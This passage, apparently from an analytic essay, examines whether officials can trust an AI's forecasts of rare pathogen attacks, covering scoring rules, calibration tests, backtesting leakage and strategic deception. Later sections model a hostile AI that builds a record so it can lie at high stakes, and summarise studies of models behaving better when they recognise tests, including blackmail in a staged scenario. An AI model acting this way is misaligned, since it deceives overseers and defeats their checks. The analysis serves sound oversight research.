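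People still find the precautionary principle persuasive, partly because they look at one of the risks and neglect the other. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) adds that under strong emotion people focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Officials who have just read a description of 100,000 deaths may give little thought to how likely those deaths are. A dishonest AI could also invoke precaution for its own ends, as Sunstein notes interested parties do. His example is European farmers, who invoked it against American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

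Defenders of precaution answer that alternatives often carry unequal risks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares saving energy with drilling for oil at sea, where only the drilling could end in catastrophe. This is a fair answer whenever a cheap and harmless alternative exists. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes and irreversible harms, and recommends paying to preserve the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later, when regulators may know more.

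The officials might get such an option by watching the building and stockpiling drugs. Suppose this would avert only 20% of the deaths and have drawbacks equivalent to 100 deaths, and a dishonest AI would gain nothing from it. At t = 0.5 it is worth 2,910 on average. The raid is worth 5,525 minus half of D, so watching is better once D exceeds 5,230. The earlier limit of 11,050 was too high because it compared the raid only with doing nothing.

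### Who supplies the other numbers

The decision to act depends on L and C as much as on p, although much of the debate about deference concerns p. If L is ten times larger, the threshold falls from 4% to 0.4%. If C is ten times larger, it rises to 40%, and the 30% forecast no longer justifies the raid. An AI could get almost any raid approved by exaggerating the death toll, even if it never exaggerated a probability, and the officials may be no better able to check the death toll than the 30% forecast.

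If the guardian AI supplies p, e, L and C, the officials who approve the raid are mostly checking its arithmetic. In the terms of *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), the AI would have gained real authority while the officials kept only the formal right to sign off.

They could at least set C themselves, before any warning arrives. But a single figure for C doesn't show who bears the loss. A raid benefits the whole city, while the burden falls on a few hundred people. Waldron criticizes Sunstein for giving this too little attention. He also objects to valuing a loss by what people would pay to avoid it, since poor people would pay less simply because they have less. A government that used this method would assign quarantines a lower C in poor districts than in rich ones, so it would send the police to poor districts more often on the same evidence.

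### One raid or a rule for raids

A government that accepts the argument once has no obvious reason to reject it next month, so the officials should ask what would happen if they followed it every time. Suppose they raid 100 groups to which the AI gives a 5% chance each, just above the threshold. If the forecasts are well calibrated, five of the groups would have released a pathogen and 95 would not. On the original figures, the raids avert 250,000 deaths on average and do harm equivalent to 200,000 deaths, a net benefit of only 500 deaths averted per raid. If people respond to 95 needless raids by avoiding doctors and health inspectors, C could rise from 2,000 to more than 2,500, and the rule would do more harm than good. The same rule with a 30% threshold would have a much larger margin.

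If the AI is dishonest, it is presumably dishonest in all 100 cases, and choosing 100 targets may let it do far more than 100 times the harm of choosing one. A single raid might close a laboratory that threatens it, but a series of raids could remove everybody able to challenge it. Officials who assess each raid separately, and find each time that D is below 11,050, could miss this cumulative harm.

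They might instead commit to ignoring forecasts they can't check. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that the threat version of the mugging disappears for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring blackmail, because a mugger who knows that threats won't work has no reason to make them. In the same way, this rule would take away a dishonest AI's reason to invent plots. But it wouldn't deter real plotters, who don't care whether the government listens to its AI, and at t = 0.5 with no D it would lead to 5,525 more deaths on average each time a warning like this one arrived.

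## What a forecasting record can show about rare threats

The expected-loss argument requires a value for t, the probability that the AI is honest and competent, and the AI's track record is an obvious way to estimate it. One proposal is to publish every forecast the AI makes, have an independent body score them all, and give its warnings authority in proportion to its record. The authorities might watch a building if a new AI warned about it, but raid it if the warning came from an AI with an excellent record. Nobody would need to follow the AI's reasoning, and its developer could earn trust through the public record.

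Even if the AI is honest and did not build its record to deceive, officials have to ask how much a good record proves about its forecasts of threats that almost never happen.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the AI gave each of n groups a small chance of releasing a pathogen, and none of them did. If the cases were independent and each had a true chance p, the probability of seeing no release was (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. After 30 cases without a release, the true rate could still be 10%. Officials need about 300 such cases before they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%.

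Even 300 cases would leave a lot of doubt. If the chance was 1% each time, the officials should expect about three releases among the 300, and three releases would be consistent with any rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. On the figures used so far, those three releases would kill 300,000 people.

High forecasts are easier to refute than low ones. If the AI gave each of nine groups a 30% chance of a release and none of them released anything, that outcome would be only 4% likely if the forecasts were right. But this test requires leaving all nine groups alone. If the 30% was correct and each release killed 100,000 people, the test would kill 270,000 people on average.

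Comparable warnings would also accumulate slowly. If the AI issued ten serious warnings a year and officials acted on half of them, only the other five could be tested, and collecting 300 resolved warnings would take 60 years. Those would be the warnings that officials had found least convincing, and the AI would have changed many times by then. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that ForecastBench can list a new model 50 days after its first forecasts because enough of its questions resolve in that time. A developer would withdraw a model before a benchmark for mass-casualty attacks recorded its first event.

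The AI could build a large record quickly by forecasting on every group it watches. If it gave each of 10,000 groups a tiny chance of a release and a year passed without one, the rule of three would put the average rate below 0.03%. That would be reassuring about the groups but would be hardly any evidence of the AI's forecasting skill, since someone who knew nothing about them could get the same record by writing "0.01%" beside every name.

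### What an average score hides

Tournaments rank forecasters by average score, and a bad error about a rare threat barely changes an average. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier score is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't remove the chance in the event itself. Forecasting q when the true probability is p therefore adds (q − p)² to the score. Saying 10% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.09², or 0.0081.

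Bastani and his co-authors once reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017, a gap they estimated at about a year of AI progress. An AI that made this tenfold error on every question would worsen its average score by less than half that gap. If only 10 of its 1,000 questions concerned such threats, the error would worsen its average by 0.000081, about a two-hundredth of the gap and too little for anyone reading the leaderboard to notice.

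With the earlier figures, a raid is worthwhile only if the probability of the threat is above 4%. If a 1% threat were reported as 10%, officials would send in the police when they should not.

Under the Brier score, an error of nine percentage points adds the same expected penalty at any probability. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is more sensitive to errors near zero. The table gives the expected penalty for some errors under both scores, using natural logarithms.

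| True chance | Forecast | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 10% for a 1% risk exactly as much as a forecast of 59% for an even chance. The log score penalizes the first error more than four times as much as the second. It also penalizes rating a 10% threat at 1% about twice as much as rating a 1% threat at 10%, which suits the pathogen case fairly well. And it penalizes rating a 1% threat at one in ten thousand, which the Brier score barely does. But under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so tournament organizers have to set a minimum forecast, and their choice of minimum matters a good deal for rare events.

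Scorers could also score threats separately, so that thousands of questions about oil prices don't dilute them. This helps, but it doesn't supply more events. For example, say 18 threats each have a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 10%. There is about a one in six chance that at least one threat comes true, in which case the exaggerator gets the better (lower) Brier score. On a longer list, the accurate forecaster would almost certainly win. But even over an unlimited number of such threats, her average score would be only slightly better than that of someone who always said "never", at 0.0099 compared with 0.0100.

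### Judging forecasters by the disasters

People seldom read tables of forecasters' scores, but they remember who predicted a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, where the public had received no warning. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal on appeal in 2015.

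*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes rewards alarmist forecasts. The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

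A forecaster who habitually predicts extremes looks better than a good forecaster when both are judged only on the days when an extreme occurs, because a good forecast of something uncertain stays well short of the extremes most of the time. The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable, since a well-informed forecaster then predicts most disasters, but attacks by small secret groups are presumably not that predictable.

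A milder version of the same mistake is to score every case but count the disasters more heavily. Suppose a scoring body gives a release ten times the weight of a quiet outcome because releases matter more. A forecaster who thinks the chance is p then gets the best expected score by reporting

10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p).

For a true belief of 1%, that comes to 9.2%, so the scoring body would have rewarded almost exactly the tenfold exaggeration described above. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating the cases by outcome and comparing forecasters within each group doesn't avoid the problem either.

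An honest AI would not exaggerate threats to look better when judged only on disasters that happened. But governments choose between AI systems, and developers choose between versions of one. If five honest systems differ in how alarmist they are and a ministry buys the one that best predicted last year's disasters, it will tend to buy the most alarmist. A developer who tunes a model on a set of famous attacks could also make it more alarmist without meaning to.

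An auditor can avoid this problem by grouping cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For example, the auditor can take every warning that put the probability at 20% or more, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true. For quantities such as death tolls, statisticians have designed scores that give more weight to extreme values and still reward honest forecasts. Using one of these scores, where lower is better, Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist scored 0.575 and the well-informed forecaster 0.018. They also found that such scores were generally no better than the ordinary log score at distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones.

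### Passing a test with no knowledge

In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. So even if the AI had thousands of resolved forecasts, and about 30% of the events it gave a 30% chance had happened, that calibration alone would not show that it knew anything about those events.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example of how a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test. The test requires only that the average forecast be close to the overall frequency of events. The forecaster starts at 50%. After that, he forecasts 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0% whenever they add up to more. Each forecast either moves the total back towards the number of events or leaves the gap unchanged, so the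 gap never exceeds half an event. After 100 forecasts, his average is therefore within half a percentage point of the actual frequency, whatever the events were.

Calibration is a harder test than this, because the frequencies have to match separately for the "10%" forecasts, the "20%" forecasts and so on. To pass it, the forecaster has to randomize. If his answers were predictable, an opponent controlling the weather could make it rain whenever he said less than 50% and keep it dry whenever he said more. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that randomizing is enough. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who picks the weather each day:

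1. Imagine that the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. He could then announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%, and in the long run the frequencies would match.
2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan, if he knows the plan.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize. It implies that a player with a good reply to every known plan also has a single randomized strategy that does as well, on average, against all of them.
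4. So the forecaster can use that strategy and be calibrated without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

The strategy needs feedback after every forecast and a fairly long run of forecasts. Hart shows that 1,000 forecasts are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 10 percentage points, and a million are enough to reduce it to one. He also reports that journals repeatedly rejected the original paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

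A more sophisticated test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and would pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, say, 95% of the time. Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it 95% of the time, however events turn out. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to testers who have unlimited data but judge only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes so far. A contract that penalizes failure doesn't help either. In their model, if an expert would always accept such a contract, an ignorant forecaster would accept it too, even if he judged it by its worst case.

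### Whether these assumptions hold

The theorems concern a forecaster who sets out to pass a calibration test, which an honest AI does not aim to do, so they don't show that every good record is a fluke. But a developer who trains a model hard on calibration could reward it for balancing its past errors, even if neither the developer nor the model intends to deceive. Passing a calibration test is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, even if the AI is honest.

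Real testers also have several advantages over the ones in the theorems. The theoretical tester has no idea how the events arise, and insists on passing every forecaster who has the true probabilities, however strange those are. Officials know a little about the world, and could accept some risk of rejecting a good forecaster with an odd theory. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester with prior beliefs can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, get a similar result by assuming that people can learn the process from data. Their forecaster must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate that test. Both approaches are hard to rely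 on for rare threats, because officials' prior beliefs about engineered pathogens are mostly guesswork, and a forecaster who has seen no releases may never learn enough to make a sharp prediction.

A forecaster who knows nothing may also need enormous computing power to pass a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A guardian AI would be close to this case if a small office scored its forecasts on a spreadsheet.

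Olszewski and Sandroni's other solution is to test forecasts about events that haven't happened. A tester could in principle expose an ignorant human forecaster by making him state in advance what he would predict after every possible history, but nobody could write that much down. An AI comes much closer to doing this, because a tester can store the model and ask it later what it would have forecast if the group had bought a different fermenter, or none. The theory is less helpful on how to use the answers. Tests of this kind exist in theory, but Foster and Vohra note that they can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

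### Comparing two forecasters

Testing is much easier when there are two forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) gives the example of one forecaster who puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% in months when another puts it at 30%. Over many such months, unemployment can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time, so at least one of them must be wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an informed one will fail, except under a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense.

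Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, reach a similar conclusion with a likelihood comparison. The tester multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and favours the forecaster with the larger product, which is equivalent to comparing their total log scores. Within a fixed number of rounds, either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two have made nearly the same forecasts, in which case picking the wrong one does little harm.

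Suppose the AI gives each of nine groups a 30% chance of a release, and the government's analysts give each 3%. If none of the nine releases anything, the likelihood ratio favours the analysts by about 19 to 1. If two do, it favours the AI by about 10 to 1. When an AI's forecasts differ this sharply from people's, people can quickly find out which forecaster is better, but again only if they leave the groups alone.

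The comparison assumes that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. If neither does, it may only select the less ignorant one, and officials still wouldn't know whether a threat he puts at 30% has a 30% chance. Foster and Vohra point out that a scoring rule can rank two forecasters but can't validate either, because the best achievable score depends on how random the events are, which the tester doesn't know. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of their test stops two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on exceptional sequences of events, but it also fails some genuine experts. The stricter version works only if the two can't coordinate their random choices, since otherwise they could act as one. Two copies of the same AI could coordinate without communicating if they generated their random numbers in the same way.

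Governments that buy forecasts could also make the seller bear some of the risk of a wrong forecast. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), the tester offers a contract whose payment depends on the outcome and sees who accepts. The paper shows that some contracts attract experts and repel charlatans when experts can gather more information after signing. Payment may not influence an AI model, but it would influence the company selling the model, which would have to decide whether it trusted the forecasts enough to sign.

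### Near misses and narrower records

If catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored, officials can score forecasts of the steps that lead to them. They can ask the AI whether a given group will order restricted equipment this month, whether an inspection of a given laboratory will find a sample missing, or whether a hospital will report an infection it can't identify. These questions resolve within weeks, and a country could ask hundreds a year. If the AI gave a 30% chance in 200 resolved forecasts, an auditor could estimate the rate at which such forecasts come true, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

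The AI can then build the warning out of such steps. For example, it might give a 75% chance that the group has a dangerous culture, a 50% chance that the group prepares a way to spread the culture if it has one, and an 80% chance of a release once the preparations are complete. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a release. Inspections of similar groups would test the forecasts about cultures, and arrests would sometimes test the forecasts about preparations. Hardly anything would test the 80%, because few groups get that far and the police try to stop the ones that do. If the right number was 8%, the chance of a release would be 3%, too low to justify a raid, even though the AI had a flawless record on every step anyone could score.

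Officials could still use near misses to identify many bad forecasters. An AI that couldn't tell which groups had microbial cultures would be no use for the rest of the forecast, and officials could discover that within a year without anyone dying.

Anyone judging an AI's forecasts of rare threats would also have to keep those results apart from its record on elections and interest rates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* shows how a combined record can mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard that scored only questions generated from data series. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of them had dropped below it. On the main leaderboard's market questions, where one-off events are more common, the best AI's Brier score was then 0.059 and the superforecasters' was 0.039 (lower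 is better). AI systems have since caught up on market questions, but in April the headline ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted geopolitical forecasts. Good Judgment also notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

Judging an AI separately in each domain leaves fewer forecasts to judge it by. If an AI has 1,000 resolved forecasts and an auditor divides them evenly among 20 domains, each domain has 50. Fifty cases in which nothing happened can't rule out a rate of 6%, which is already above the threshold for a raid. The auditor could give some weight to the other domains, since an AI that forecasts wars, epidemics and crime well is probably better at forecasting plots than one that is bad at all three. How much weight they deserve has to be measured. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main task for researchers now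 is to learn how AI forecasters' success decays on less ordinary kinds of question. Auditors could measure this for the steps described above by checking whether the systems that lead on public questions also lead on inspections. Until someone has done so, anyone who gives an AI authority over raids because it won a tournament is guessing how far its skill carries over.

### Replaying past crises

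Researchers can test an AI on many more cases by using past events. In this method, called backtesting, they give the AI what people knew on some past date, ask for a forecast and compare it with what happened. A government could test an AI on decades of intelligence files in a week, without having to refrain from acting against a real group to see what it would do.

Scoring an AI only on past disasters rewards it for raising the alarm, in the way Lerch et al. describe. The test also needs groups that looked equally suspicious but did nothing. Agencies probably kept thinner files on those groups, so an AI might learn to treat a thick file as a sign of an attack.

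The questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down in 2024. Before the shutdown, people would reasonably have asked about its 2025 results, but a program that writes questions from later news reports will rarely produce such a question, because a closed company gets little news coverage. The paper's solution is to use only questions for which someone could confirm every possible answer at the time of the test. This would exclude many questions about secret plots, because if a group did nothing, nobody can confirm that it never planned anything.

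A harder problem is that the AI's training data may already include the outcome. Language models learn from text written up to a cutoff date, so testing them on earlier events measures memory as well as foresight. *WorldReasoner* (2026) measured this effect by dropping questions that had opened before each model's cutoff. The score hardly changed for GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. Many of the questions had opened before GPT-5.4's cutoff of August 2025, and counting them made the model look substantially better at forecasting than it was.

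*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they knew with models that really didn't know, and found that the instruction was no substitute for real ignorance. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their own beliefs date from after the cutoff. The paper's system instead splits the model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one and keeps only those it can verify predate the cutoff. That may not catch a hunch that the model never states. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), larger models also remember more. A guardian AI would therefore be among the hardest systems to test this way.

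An AI's memory of how past cases turned out would be particularly misleading when testing its threat forecasts. Successful attacks are far better known than groups that gave up, so an AI that recognized the famous cases and gave low probabilities to the rest would seem very good at telling which threats would lead to attacks. Changing the names and places would help only if it kept the AI from recognizing the cases.

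If the AI can search the web during the replay, it can find the answer there too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and found that both let through later information, which substantially inflated the scores. Sites had updated old articles without changing the date, or had placed links to newer stories beside them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a subtler example, a search result explaining how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

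Better filters reduce the problem considerably. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 137 (1.37%) contained a fact from after the cutoff. An AI labelled the results, and human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in 1,000 of the results labelled clean. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the results labelled clean, or about 30 more, could still be leaks. Even at this low rate, if leaks were scattered at random and an AI read 50 results for each question, it would see at least one leak on about half the questions.

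Intelligence archives have an advantage here because an agency can preserve a file as it stood on a given day and keep the AI off the web. But the agency can't remove what the model learned in training. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as giving the questions to an AI with all knowledge of modern events removed. A laboratory could attempt this by training a model only on text from before 1990, for example, and asking it about the decades since. However, that model would have read far less than the guardian AI, so its record wouldn't measure the guardian AI's own forecasting.

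## Forecasters that may mislead on purpose

An AI could also build a good record so that people will believe it when it later lies. A strategic forecaster chooses its reports to influence what listeners do, and accurate reports may serve its purposes for years. Nobody has shown that any AI forecaster works this way. But until a dishonest AI lies, its record would look much like an honest one's, so officials need some other way to tell them apart.

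### Building trust and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. Only actions can show reliability, so even an adviser with bad motives has reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while. The theory also describes when such an adviser benefits from exploiting the resulting reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the idea to politics and include spies among their examples. In their account, an enemy gains by behaving like a friend, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits their reputation.

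A small calculation shows when a hostile AI would do so. Suppose the officials' trust is worth 1 unit a month to it, perhaps as influence over minor decisions, and it values each month's benefit 5% less than the month before. From next month onwards, keeping their trust is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on, which adds up to 19. In general, if trust is worth b a month and the discount factor is δ, a lie that ends the relationship pays only when the gain G satisfies

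G > δb ÷ (1 − δ).

This AI would tell the truth about a request that could gain it 5, but lie about a raid that could gain it 100. If the officials have only received small requests, the AI has behaved exactly as an honest one would. Officials who started out thinking it 50% likely that the AI was honest should therefore still think so after a thousand accurate forecasts about such requests.

A clean record is some evidence of honesty if some hostile AIs would lie early rather than wait for higher stakes. If half of the hostile AIs would have lied by now, a clean record raises the probability that an AI is honest from 50% to 67%. More years without a lie at the same stakes might add very little evidence, because the remaining hostile AIs are the ones willing to wait.

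The example so far assumes that officials discover every lie. If they discover a lie only with probability q, lying is worthwhile for the AI whenever the gain exceeds q × 19. Officials are unlikely to discover a lie that leads to a raid, because nobody can observe what the group would have done without the raid. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the limit falls to 1.9, and even the lie worth 5 becomes worthwhile. The AI therefore has the least reason to be honest about forecasts that officials cannot check, which are the ones where they most want to rely on its track record.

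A mediocre forecasting record can also mislead. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) studied a known adversary that may have a secret source of intelligence. The adversary avoids using what it knows in order to seem ignorant, and its target then acts more openly. An AI could likewise deliberately make mediocre forecasts for a time, and its overseers would then underestimate what it could do to them.

Officials might respond by relying on the AI for small decisions first and gradually moving to larger ones. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows why this can work for a while. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement in the paper's model starts with small stakes and increases them, because a biased party behaves well as long as it has more to gain later. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. The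 biased party in the model receives advice instead of giving it, but a biased forecaster would have a similar incentive. Officials could get many honest forecasts this way, but the forecaster would lose that incentive at the biggest decision, because it would have nothing more to gain later.

### Shading a forecast towards a policy

An AI might share most of the officials' aims but want somewhat stronger action than they do. It would then be tempted to report a 40% risk when it believed the risk was 30%. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of advice, which economists call cheap talk because sending a false message carries no penalty in itself. They found that the adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

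Suppose the probability an AI actually assigns to a threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Officials want the strength of their response, on a 100-point scale, to match that probability, but the AI always wants it 10 points higher. If they took its figure literally, it would add 10. If they subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20. Each further correction would lead it to add another 10, so no exact figure is credible.

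The AI can still credibly report "below 30%" or "above 30%". Officials would respond at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If the AI's estimate were exactly 30%, it would prefer a response of 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it would gain nothing by choosing one range over the other. It would prefer the weaker response if its estimate were lower and the stronger response if it were higher, so it has no reason to name the wrong range. The ranges would be different if the AI were more or less biased.

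| How much stronger a response the AI wants | Ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64%, 64–100% |
| 10 points | 0–30%, 30–100% |
| 25 points or more | None |

If the AI's bias is 2 points, officials who receive the pathogen forecast of 30% should read it as somewhere between 16% and 36%. If the bias is 10 points, they couldn't tell 35% from 95%. Both cases optimistically assume that the officials know how biased the AI is. *Cheap Talk Game* applies the same model to people who lobby governments about cyberwarfare, and concludes that the two sides can reach a stable understanding of the threat but will almost inevitably lose some information.

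An AI that constantly exaggerates is easier to catch than one that lies on a single occasion. If events that the AI gives a 30% chance happen only 20% of the time, an auditor with about 150 such forecasts has roughly an 80% chance of noticing. If the AI exaggerated only on questions where it wanted to influence policy, the auditor would have far fewer exaggerated forecasts to check.

Suspicion can also distort the advice of an honest forecaster. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or may always want stronger action. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a threat, an honest AI is right 90% of the time, and a biased AI always warns. Officials initially think there is a 50% chance that their AI is honest.

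| What happens | Probability that the AI is honest |
|---|---|
| It gives the all-clear | 100% |
| It warns, and the threat is real | 47% |
| It warns, and the threat is not real | 9% |

Even a correct warning reduces trust in the AI somewhat, because a biased AI would certainly have given it, while an honest one might have missed the threat. An honest AI that wants officials to listen next year may therefore keep quiet about a plot today. Morris shows that if the adviser's reputation matters enough compared with the present decision, the advice conveys no information. But watching reputations also restrains biased advisers and helps to expose them, and any of these effects can outweigh the others, so he doesn't conclude that people should ignore reputations. Still, a ministry that dismisses an AI after one false alarm should expect its successor to give fewer correct warnings.

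### Reporting what the graders would believe

An AI can report something other than what it has concluded without having a hostile goal, or even a preferred policy, because training may have taught it to say what its graders find convincing. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

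Suppose people watch a diamond in a vault through a camera and reward an AI for answers about the diamond that look correct to them. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might infer the theft from other sensors while the people still saw a diamond. In training, the AI would have earned the same reward for reporting what it had inferred as for reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers differ only when the camera fools the people, and then they would reward the wrong one.

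Suppose analysts graded the guardian AI's practice forecasts by how reasonable they looked. From the forty thousand purchase records, the AI might have worked out that the real chance of a release is 1%, because the fermenter belongs to a yeast supplier, or that it is 90%, by an argument no analyst would accept. If a good analyst would estimate 30% from the same records, the AI would report 30% in both cases. The officials would get only a competent human's estimate, even though they trusted the AI because it was better than any human.

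Unlike in the vault case, many forecasts eventually resolve, so developers can partly address the problem by rewarding the AI for matching events instead of opinions. This doesn't help with questions that never resolve, such as what a raided group would have done, or with what the AI says about its reasons. Testers could also try the AI on old cases in which the evidence misled the experts and the truth came out later. If the AI repeats the experts' mistakes when it had the means to avoid them, it may be predicting its graders' opinions. No known method reliably makes an AI report what it has worked out when nobody can grade the answer.

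### How models behave when they think it is a test

Officials can copy an AI, which nobody can do with a human spy. They could test the copies in a thousand invented situations where lying would bring about a large raid. If the AI could not distinguish these from real situations, it would have to be honest in both or be caught lying in the tests. The plan fails to the extent that the AI can recognize a test.

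Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given a random test and a random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

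A model can behave very differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave Claude Opus 4 full access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version, they told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the runs were grouped by what the model said. Whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem more attractive.

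In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test, but its written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied how much the reasoning mentioned this, the model took fewer covert actions the more it did so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests.

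Testers ran into the problem again in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These studies measured blackmail and covert rule-breaking in staged scenarios, not forecasts, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The studies also don't show that any model behaves well in tests in order to win trust. A model may just have learned that certain situations call for good behaviour.

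Researchers could study forecasts directly by asking a model the same question twice, once as a quiz item and once as the basis for a raid. If both versions ask for the chance of a release if no one intervenes, an honest model should give the same number each time. A higher number before a raid would be a worrying sign that the model was exaggerating the threat. Matching numbers would be reassuring only if the model believed that its second answer could lead to a real raid.

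### Whether the numbers fit together

People can sometimes catch a forecaster in a contradiction without knowing the truth. Probabilities for related questions must obey certain rules, and officials can put the questions to separate copies of the AI and compare the answers. For the pathogen forecast, the rules include these:

| Questions | How honest answers must fit |
|---|---|
| Will the group release a pathogen within 60 days? Will it not? | The two add up to 100% |
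| The same question in different words | The two are equal |
| Will it release one within 60 days? Within 90? | The second is at least as high |
| Does it have a culture? If so, will it prepare to spread it? If both, will it release it? Will all three happen? | The first three multiply to give the fourth |

If the AI gives 75%, 50% and 80% for the three steps but 45% for all of them together, at least one of the four figures must be wrong, because the first three multiply to 30%. Officials still wouldn't know which figure was wrong.

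Betting can measure how bad a contradiction is. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. Someone could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. This guaranteed profit is called arbitrage, and a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent never offers it.

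Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a score. They imagine a market that pays a trader by the logarithm of the probabilities, and they calculate the largest profit the trader could guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability r, the score is

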